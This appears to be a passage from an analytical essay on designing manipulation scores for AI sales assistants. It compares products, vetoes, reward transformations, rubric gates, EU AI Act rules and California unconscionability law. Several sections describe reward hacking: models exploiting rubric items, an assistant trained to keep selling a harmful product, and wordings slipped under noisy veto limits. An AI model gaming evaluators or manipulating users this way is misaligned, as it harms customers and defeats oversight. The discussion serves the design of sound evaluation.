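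If a developer multiplies covertness by harm and uses the result as a penalty instead of a test, the penalty rewards openness most when harm is greatest. Suppose she subtracts 10 × covertness × harm. At the start, the penalty falls by 8 per unit of covertness removed and by 6 per unit of harm removed, so both are worth reducing. But once covertness falls below 0.5, harm adds more to sales than to the penalty, and the assistant has a reason to restore any harm it had removed. It ends up completely open, with harm at 0.8 and no penalty. If a worse product then became available, the assistant could sell that without penalty too.

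With a penalty of 10 × the maximum, only harm affects the penalty at first because it is the higher rating. Once harm falls to 0.6, the two ratings are equal, and both must fall to reduce the penalty further. Each unit they fall together lowers the reward by 6 and the penalty by 10, so both fall to 0. With a weaker penalty of 5.5 × the maximum, both would stop at 0.6.

Taking the maximum stops openness from offsetting harm, but it also gives the assistant no reason to stay open while the harm score is higher than the covertness score. If harm stays at 0.8, covertness can rise from 0.6 to 0.8 without changing the penalty, which increases only once covertness exceeds harm.

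### Vetoes between pairs of options

In 1968, Bernard Roy proposed a way to combine voting with vetoes, which became the basis of the ELECTRE family of ranking methods. As Bouyssou and Pirlot describe it, the analyst compares options in pairs and notes which dimensions favour each one. She concludes that the first option is better if the dimensions favouring it are important enough and no dimension strongly favours the second.

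In TACTIC, a related method, the first condition is

weights favouring x > ρ × weights favouring y + ε,

where ρ is greater than 1 and ε is zero or more, so a narrow majority may not be enough. The weights work like votes and don't set an exchange rate, so a committee could reasonably use them to express importance.

Suppose one assistant is better than another on incentive, intent and covertness but far worse on harm. With M's weights, the vote in its favour is 0.7 to 0.3. The veto prevents the evaluator from concluding that it is better, but she can't conclude that the other one is better either. ELECTRE can leave such a pair unranked, which is accurate but awkward for a company that has to choose a supplier. This veto depends on the gap in harm between two assistants, whereas the harm veto in the savings example depends on how harmful a single message is.

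Bouyssou and Pirlot see the main advantage of these methods as practical. An additive value function needs a detailed study of trade-offs, which takes time and is hard for the people answering the questions. A voting method with vetoes needs much less. But its results may form a cycle, as they do for these three messages when intent also varies and every dimension has one vote.

| Message | Covertness | Harm | Intent |
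|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Message X is worse than message Y on covertness and harm, Y is worse than Z on covertness and intent, and Z is worse than X on harm and intent. Ranking each pair by the majority of the three dimensions therefore produces a circle, with no message the worst. In each pair, the order is reversed on the third dimension, by a gap of 0.6. A veto on any ranking opposed by a gap above 0.5 would break the circle, but it would leave all three messages unranked.

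A committee could require transitivity, which means that if x is worse than y and y is worse than z, x must also be worse than z. This is stricter than avoiding circles. Bouyssou and Pirlot present a theorem that if a strictly non-compensatory ordering is transitive and each dimension has at least three levels, some group of dimensions must form an oligarchy. A message that is worse than another on every dimension in the group ranks worse overall, and a message that is worse on any one of them can't rank better overall. If harm is the only dimension in the group, the message that is worse on harm always ranks worse. If the group contains all four dimensions, a message that is better than another on any dimension can't rank worse, which is the problem that led evaluators to want a single number.

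Some organizations have adopted vetoes because their weighted sums gave bad results. *Discrete Decision Problems with Large Number of Criteria* (Wierzbicki, Granat and Makowski, 2007) describes a Polish law that required public bodies to publish the weights they would use to judge bids. Organizers found that they had to pick either the cheapest and worst offer or the best and most expensive one. Some added strict side conditions that bids had to meet, which was difficult but in keeping with the law. Others added vague criteria such as "the degree of satisfaction", which were legal but made it easier to hide corruption. A company that publishes its manipulation weights could be tempted to add vague criteria too if the results embarrassed it.

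### The Human Development Index changes its formula

In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme replaced the arithmetic mean in its Human Development Index with a geometric mean. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, gives the two formulas. The old index was

(life + schooling + income) ÷ 3,

and the new one is

(life × schooling × income)^(1/3),

with each component rescaled first. The programme wanted to stop treating the three as perfect substitutes. These components measure good things, so a product is the right way round for that purpose.

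Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated the value of a year of life implied by the new formula, meaning the extra income per person that would keep a country's score the same if its life expectancy fell by a year. The value was $0.51 a year for Zimbabwe, then the poorest country, or less than 0.3% of its average income. It was $5.51 for Liberia and about $9,000 for the richest countries. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest.

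A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by 52 cents per person and shortened lives by a year would therefore have counted as human development. The old index also put a seemingly low value on life in poor countries, but the geometric mean lowered that value in all but eight of the 169 countries. Ravallion (2012) added in a journal version, *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, that the new index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

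The formula explains why. Under a geometric mean with equal powers, a small fall in the life component is offset by a rise in the income component that is

income component ÷ life component

times as large. When the income component is close to zero, a tiny gain in income makes up for a large loss of life. The change was meant to make the components less interchangeable, but it made income an even cheaper substitute for life in the countries where people die youngest.

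Ravallion accepts that rich people can and do spend more to live longer, and he doesn't claim to know how far an index should reflect this. He criticizes the Human Development Index's reports for never discussing the trade-offs. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, a reply in the *Review of Income and Wealth* to the alternative he proposed, finds that his alternative has more sensible trade-offs but that the Human Development Index produces more sensible rankings. An evaluator should probably check both the trade-offs and the rankings.

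A manipulation score that multiplied covertness by harm would also let a decrease in one offset an increase in the other. The exchange rate would be harm ÷ covertness, which is 18 for message A. If the assistant reduced A's covertness from 0.05 to 0.045, the message's harm could rise from 0.9 to the maximum of 1 without changing the product.

Multiplying openness by safety fixes A, whose exchange rate falls to about 0.11. But it creates the same problem for B, which has an openness of 0.05. If B's covertness fell from 0.95 to 0.94, its harm could rise from 0.1 to 0.25 without changing the product, and the user would still have almost no idea what was happening. A product has no single exchange rate to check, so anyone who replaces a sum with a product should repeat the committee's swap at both ends of each scale.

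Products do have one clear technical advantage, which Tofallis stresses: dividing all the ratings on a dimension by the same number doesn't change the ranking. In the earlier rank-reversal example, message P had covertness of 0.5 and a loss of $400, and Q had 0.2 and $800. Multiplying covertness by loss gives 200 for P and 160 for Q, so P ranks worse whatever the largest loss in the batch is.

### Transforming rewards before adding them

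A developer can also keep the sum but change what goes into it. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) studied how to train a model to be both helpful and harmless. They began with two reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then score new answers. They note that adding the two scores lets a high one make up for a low one.

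They first compare each answer with a reference answer that is good enough. The probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference is p, and the transformed reward is log p. Adding the transformed rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness gives

log p₁ + log p₂ = log(p₁ × p₂),

which is the log of the probability that the answer is good on both counts, provided that the two judgements are independent once the answer is fixed.

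Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.9 on both properties, while another has 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. The original rewards are log-odds, which stretch the scale near 0 and 1, and the two answers have equal totals. After the transformation, the answers are compared by the product of their probabilities, which is 0.81 for the first and about 0.45 for the second. This favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8. The transformation also removes most of the benefit of raising a probability that is already high. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 on one property would make an answer about 10 times as likely under the raw reward, but only about 1.01 times as likely under the new one.

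Wang and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They compared it with ordinary weighted sums, trying nine weightings and reporting the best. The transformed rewards produced more answers that beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the two rewards tended to be closer together. In tests with a single reward, the trained model relied less on shortcuts such as turning everything into a list or telling people to see a professional. The model is now old, and one of the two evaluators was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. The other evaluator, a larger PaLM 2 model, gave similar results in the single-reward tests.

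This method limits compensation but doesn't eliminate it, because probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 give the same product as 0.45 and 1. It also leaves part of the weighting to the choice of reference answer. If the reference answer scores lower on harmlessness, other answers can beat it more easily, and training then concentrates on helpfulness. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) makes the same criticism of sums and also transforms the rewards before adding them.

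### Vetoes in rubric training

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, added vetoes to a checklist-based reward, so an answer that fails a critical item can lose the reward it earned on all the others. They found that models quickly learned to exploit particular items, so they examined answers with suspiciously high rewards, identified the common tricks and wrote a rubric to catch them. With this rubric, they could train for longer without the sudden jumps in reward that had spoiled earlier runs.

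Their model, trained from Qwen3-30B-A3B, improved from 65.3 to 70.5 on average across seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence and following instructions. But they also changed the data, trained in stages and used other non-linear ways of combining ratings, so the gain doesn't show what effect the veto had.

Vetoes of varying strictness have since become common in this kind of work. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the whole reward by a set of yes-or-no checks, so failing any check reduces the reward to zero. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the answer and for everything it did well. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives no reward if one essential item scores below 0.5 or if two are only partly met. *RUBAS* (2026), which concerns the safety of AI agents, is milder. Breaking a strict rule leads to a penalty score on that dimension only,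 and the score is still a weighted sum of the dimensions, so good results elsewhere can offset the penalty.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the clearest comparison with a plain sum. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medical checklists. It measured coverage (how much of a checklist the answers met) and appropriateness, judged by doctor-written criteria not used in training. The paper's own method, ProRubric, sorts the checklist items into two to five groups. A group earns credit only if all its items are met and the answer avoids a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care.

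| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric did better than the sum on both measures, but its answers were still much less appropriate than the untrained model's. This may be partly because its groups are added together, so one group can offset another. Having a judge give the original checklist one overall mark, with no vetoes, also helped. It recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness, slightly more than grouping the items without rewording them.

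A test on 300 clinical cases, run before any training, shows what each rule would reward. Deleting the key advice from an answer lowered the sum by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase did, but lowered the ProRubric reward by 2.2. Adding a needless high-risk test raised the sum by 0.3 but lowered the ProRubric reward by 5.8. A developer could check a manipulation score the same way, by rewriting a few hundred messages to be more covert or more harmful and measuring how the reward changes.

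Strict rules can also make training worse. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied checklists in which some items depend on others. For example, an answer shouldn't get credit for using evidence well if the evidence is false. The study compared a plain sum with a hard gate and a soft gate, using average scores on medical, writing and legal tasks. The hard gate removes all credit for an item whose prerequisite fails. The soft gate reduces the credit according to how likely the failure is and how much it matters.

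| Model | Plain sum | Hard gate | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than the sum on both models. Lv and colleagues consider such gates brittle when judges make mistakes, because one wrong "no" can remove credit the answer deserved. ProRubric may have been less affected by this problem because its judge gives a single verdict on each group, so errors on separate items have less chance to accumulate.

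A bank might still choose a hard gate on harm over a soft one, accepting the loss of about two and a half points of average quality to prevent customers from losing their savings. None of these experiments rated covertness or financial harm, so I can't tell from them how large the loss would be for a manipulation score.

### Cliffs and noisy ratings

A veto treats harm of 0.69 and 0.70 as completely different, though no judge can reliably tell them apart. In a one-off survey, this affects only the few messages near the limit, but training tends to move messages toward the limit. For example, if an assistant's usual message has harm of 0.3 and extra harm adds 5 per unit to its reward, raising harm to just under 0.7 increases the reward by almost 2 without triggering the veto. If the committee set the limit at the most harm it could tolerate in a rare case, that level of harm could become normal.

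Rating errors also matter more with a veto, because it depends on a single rating, than in a sum, where errors on different dimensions partly cancel. Suppose harm ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. A message with true harm of 0.8 will then pass a veto at 0.7 about 31% of the time, and one with true harm of 0.6 will fail it just as often. If the assistant tries four wordings of the harmful message, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 77%. Training will then reinforce a wording whose harm the judge underrated.

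Random rating errors also bias a maximum upwards. If a message truly rates 0.5 on all four dimensions, and each rating has random error of the same size, the highest of the four will average about 0.71.

The evaluator could lower the veto limit to leave a margin for error. To pass a message with true harm of 0.7 no more than 5% of the time, she would have to set the limit at about 0.37. That would also block more than a third of messages whose true harm is only 0.3, and many of those could be useful advice with a small fee attached.

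Better ratings would have fewer drawbacks than a wide margin. If she averaged four ratings of harm with independent errors, the standard deviation of the error would shrink to 0.1, and a message with true harm of 0.8 would pass the original veto 16% of the time instead of 31%. Asking the same language model four times might not achieve this, since it could make the same mistake each time.

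## How legal tests combine hidden influence and harm

Legal tests also have to turn hidden influence and harm into a yes-or-no decision. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems, and California's courts can refuse to enforce a contract that is too unfair. Both tests require a fault in how one side influenced the other and a fault in the outcome. Each fault must be serious enough by itself under the EU test, while under the California test a serious fault of one kind can partly make up for a minor fault of the other.

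### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, published that month, divide it into four conditions.

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
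3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

All four conditions must hold, and a plausible causal link must connect the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

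Covertness corresponds roughly to the second condition and harm to the fourth, though the ban also covers manipulation that people notice but can't resist. Either the intention or the effect of distorting behaviour satisfies part of the third condition. The Commission cites Carroll and colleagues when it warns that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data without anyone intending it.

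Under the ban, extreme covertness can't make up for a lack of harm. One of the Commission's examples is a therapy chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It falls outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. M would flag it, since ratings of 1 for incentive, intent and covertness give a weighted score of 0.7 even if harm is zero.

Severe harm can't make up for the absence of a manipulative technique. An assistant that accurately describes a ruinous fund and leaves the user free to decide is engaging in lawful persuasion, however much the user loses.

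A weighted sum doesn't measure the causal link between hidden influence and harm. Suppose an assistant secretly reorders a list of savings accounts and, in the same message, openly and accurately describes a ruinous fund. The user ignores the list and buys the fund. An evaluator might rate the message high on both covertness and harm, so M would flag it, even though the hidden reordering didn't cause the user's loss.

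The EU test allows offsetting within the harm condition, but greater secrecy cannot make minor harm significant. The European Commission tells authorities to consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether the damage lasts. Brief, reversible effects may count for less unless they happen often. In the smoking example, the Commission treats the discomfort of quitting as "outweighed by the long-term benefits" to health.

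### Does too much manipulation escape?

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold for the ban as high, with "some highly subjective elements". Critics worry that manipulation can stay below that threshold if it works slowly or does a little harm to each of many people.

In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) describes how a therapy chatbot could reinforce someone's low mood over months of conversations, none of which looks important on its own. Krook accepts that the Act covers harm that builds up over time but doubts it will prevent this kind. Telling users they are talking to an AI may not help, because they can still become attached to it, and some evidence suggests that such labels increase trust.

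Franklin and colleagues raised a related problem with a 2023 draft of the Act, which targeted the distortion of behaviour but not of preferences. A system might change someone's preferences now and cause harmful behaviour much later. The final text still refers to behaviour, although the European Commission also counts interference with how people form opinions and beliefs.

The ban is harder to apply when harm is spread thinly over many people. If the assistant sent message B, the silent reordering, to a million people and it cost each of them $3, they would lose $3 million in total. The Commission considers the number of people relevant, but it also expects the effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". The ban therefore probably wouldn't cover B, however many people received it.

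The reply is that a ban needs to be narrow. The Act has four levels of risk, and prohibition is the most severe response. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A fine that large could discourage companies from offering useful products if they couldn't tell which ones were illegal.

Practices that the ban does not cover may still break other laws. The European Commission points out that EU consumer law does not require significant harm. Authorities only have to show that a misleading or aggressive practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision about a transaction. A bank that silently reordered its savings accounts could therefore face action under consumer law. The EU's Digital Services Act also prohibits dark patterns on online platforms.

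This is a good reply for message B if someone enforces the other laws. It is weaker for Krook's therapy chatbot, because a user whose mental health slowly worsens may not be buying anything.

### California's sliding scale

California courts can refuse to enforce a contract, or part of one, that they find unconscionable. They look for two kinds of unfairness. Procedural unconscionability concerns how the parties made the contract, including surprise, such as a term hidden in dense print, and oppression, such as a lack of any real choice. Substantive unconscionability concerns terms that are too harsh or one-sided.

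Surprise resembles covertness, but oppression can be open. For example, someone who reads every word of a contract may still have to sign it to keep her job.

In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that both procedural unfairness and unfair terms must be present, though not to the same degree. The harsher the terms, the less procedural unfairness a court needs to find, and vice versa. One can therefore offset the other, but if either is missing entirely, the contract remains enforceable.

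*Sliding Scales of Justice?*, a law review history of the doctrine, contrasts the sliding scale with the approach of courts elsewhere, which set a separate, fixed threshold for each kind. Their tests are structured much like the EU ban, but a growing majority of courts now use a sliding scale.

In *Carboni v. Arrospide* (1991), the first California decision to rely on the scale, a desperate borrower had taken out a $99,000 loan at 200% interest. The court called the procedural unfairness slight but found the contract unconscionable because the interest was ten times the standard rate.

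### How the scale worked for Ken Kho

The sliding scale worked in the other direction in *OTO, L.L.C. v. Kho* (Corrigan, 2019). Ken Kho was a service technician at a Toyota dealership in Oakland. After he had worked there for three years, a junior employee brought several documents to his workstation and waited while he signed them. This took three or four minutes, and Kho had no chance to read them. The dealership paid him by the job, so any time he spent reading would have reduced his pay.

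One document required Kho to take almost any dispute with the dealership to private arbitration. The clause was a single paragraph of 51 lines, full of references to statutes, in type that he measured at 7 points and the dealership at 8.5. Nobody explained it to him or gave him a copy.

By signing, Kho gave up the right to have California's Labor Commissioner decide a claim for unpaid wages. That procedure is informal and largely free. An official can explain terms and help question witnesses, and if the employer appeals, the commissioner may represent a worker who can't afford a lawyer. In exchange, Kho got a process much like an ordinary lawsuit, with formal pleadings and rules of evidence. A retired judge would hear the case, and Kho would have to work out how to find one.

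Kho left in 2014 and claimed unpaid wages. The commissioner's hearing officer awarded him $102,912 in wages and $55,634 in damages, interest and penalties, while the dealership tried to force the dispute into arbitration.

The Court of Appeal found an "extraordinarily high" degree of procedural unfairness but nothing substantively unconscionable in the terms. It ruled for the dealership because no amount of pressure and small print could make up for the absence of unfair terms.

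The California Supreme Court agreed that the procedure was unfair, but it also found some unfairness in the terms and refused to enforce them. Corrigan held that when the procedural unfairness is substantial, even "a relatively low degree" of substantive unfairness may suffice. She added that the case would have been different if the dealership had used a legible format and fairly understandable language, or given Kho a reasonable chance to get advice. The same terms might then have been enforceable.

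### Why let the scale slide?

Justice Chin, the only dissenter in *OTO v. Kho*, asked what "relatively low" was relative to, and how low was enough. Most employees can't realistically refuse a contract when their job depends on it, so he expected the ruling to threaten nearly all compulsory arbitration agreements in employment. He also suspected a kind of double counting, asking why it mattered that Kho had no time to read the text if it was almost impossible to understand.

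Courts' use of a sliding scale came after worries about unpredictable results. In the 1960s, California's legislature declined to write the doctrine of unconscionability into its statutes, partly because of the uncertainty it might create, and added it only in 1979. But fixed thresholds don't remove the uncertainty. Under the EU ban, an authority still has to decide case by case whether harm is significant.

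Courts have seldom explained why they use a sliding scale, and *Sliding Scales of Justice?* notes that *Armendariz* gave no rationale. *OTO v. Kho* does give a reason for letting an unfair process count for more. Courts enforce arbitration agreements because people chose them voluntarily, and that justification is weaker if an employer got the signature through pressure and surprise.

The law review article defends offsetting in the other direction on the grounds that someone who accepts terrible terms probably didn't know about them or had no choice, so harsh terms are evidence of an unfair process. An evaluator who doesn't know how much a user understood could reason the same way. If the user agreed to invest in a ruinous fund, the assistant may have hidden something. But this reasoning doesn't justify offsetting when the evaluator already has good evidence that the message was open.

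*Sliding Scales of Justice?* goes further and argues that extreme unfairness of one kind should sometimes be enough, with no minimum required of the other. The main objection is that judges could then cancel harsh terms that people had knowingly and freely accepted.

In February 2026 the California Supreme Court limited what can count towards the required minimum of substantive unfairness. In *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan*, a job applicant had five minutes to review a packet that contained an arbitration agreement in tiny, blurred print. According to the National Law Review, the trial court found a "very high" degree of procedural unfairness and a "low to moderate" degree of substantive unfairness. The Supreme Court held that illegible print can't make a fair term substantively unfair, as Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Holds That Legibility And Prominence Of Arbitration Provisions* (2026)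 reports. It sent the case back to the trial court. The Chief Justice dissented and, according to Horvitz & Levy, would have required arbitration.

A manipulation score needs a similar rule. If an evaluator raises the harm rating just because the assistant hid something, a response can meet the minimum for harm without causing any actual harm.

### The four messages under each test

The savings messages show how the two structures differ. The versions of the legal tests below are heavily simplified and aren't legal advice. They assume the message distorted the user's decision and caused the harm, and they ignore that California's courts judge contracts rather than messages.

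The EU-style test flags a message if process and harm both rate at least 0.5. The California-style test requires at least 0.2 on each and a sum of at least 1, as M does when incentive and intent are both 0.5. The process rating is the message's covertness, except in the second row, where it also counts open pressure. Message E, which is new, hides a moderate fee, so, like Kho's agreement, it combines a very unfair process with mildly unfair terms.

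| Message | Process | Harm | M | EU-style test | California-style test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open push into a ruinous fund | 0.05 | 0.9 | passes | passes | passes |
| A, counting the pressure | 0.3 | 0.9 | flagged | passes | flagged |
| B: silent reordering at almost no cost | 0.95 | 0.1 | flagged | passes | passes |
| C: middling on both | 0.45 | 0.45 | passes | passes | passes |
| D: fairly high on both | 0.6 | 0.6 | flagged | flagged | flagged |
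| E: hidden moderate fee | 0.9 | 0.3 | flagged | passes | flagged |

M flags B, but neither legal test does, because B does too little harm to meet either test's minimum. The California-style test flags E because E's secrecy makes up for its moderate harm.

The result for A depends on whether open pressure counts as an unfair process. California's courts count oppression, and A's harm is so high that a process rating of 0.2 would be enough. The EU-style test would require a rating of 0.5, which might represent pressure that the user can see but can't resist.

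With these thresholds, the California-style test flags every message that the EU-style test flags, and M flags every message that the California-style test flags. If the process and harm ratings were unrelated and evenly spread, M would flag 50% of messages, the California-style test 46% and the EU-style test 25%. Adding a minimum of 0.2 for each rating therefore changes few verdicts, but those are for the most lopsided messages, such as B.

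### Where the law allows offsetting

Both tests allow considerations of the same kind to offset each other, such as how severe harm is and how long it lasts. Neither allows a bad process to make up for a complete lack of harm. The tests differ when a bad process and harm are both present but one is mild.

The two tests may differ partly because meeting them has different consequences. A system that meets the AI Act's test is banned, its provider can face an enormous fine, and companies need to know before launch whether they are at risk. When California's test is met, a court won't enforce a particular agreement or term, and the judge can examine the facts afterwards. An evaluator deciding whether to release a model is more like the EU regulator, while one reviewing a single complaint is more like the judge.

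Both structures can allow the behaviour that training encouraged in the sales assistant, which gave up secrecy but kept selling a harmful product. Employers can similarly make a contract easier to read without changing its terms. *Sliding Scales of Justice?* reports that after *OTO v. Kho*, a law firm that represents businesses suggested legible type, translations and more time to read. But the article argues that employers may hesitate to include offensive terms if workers are more likely to read them.
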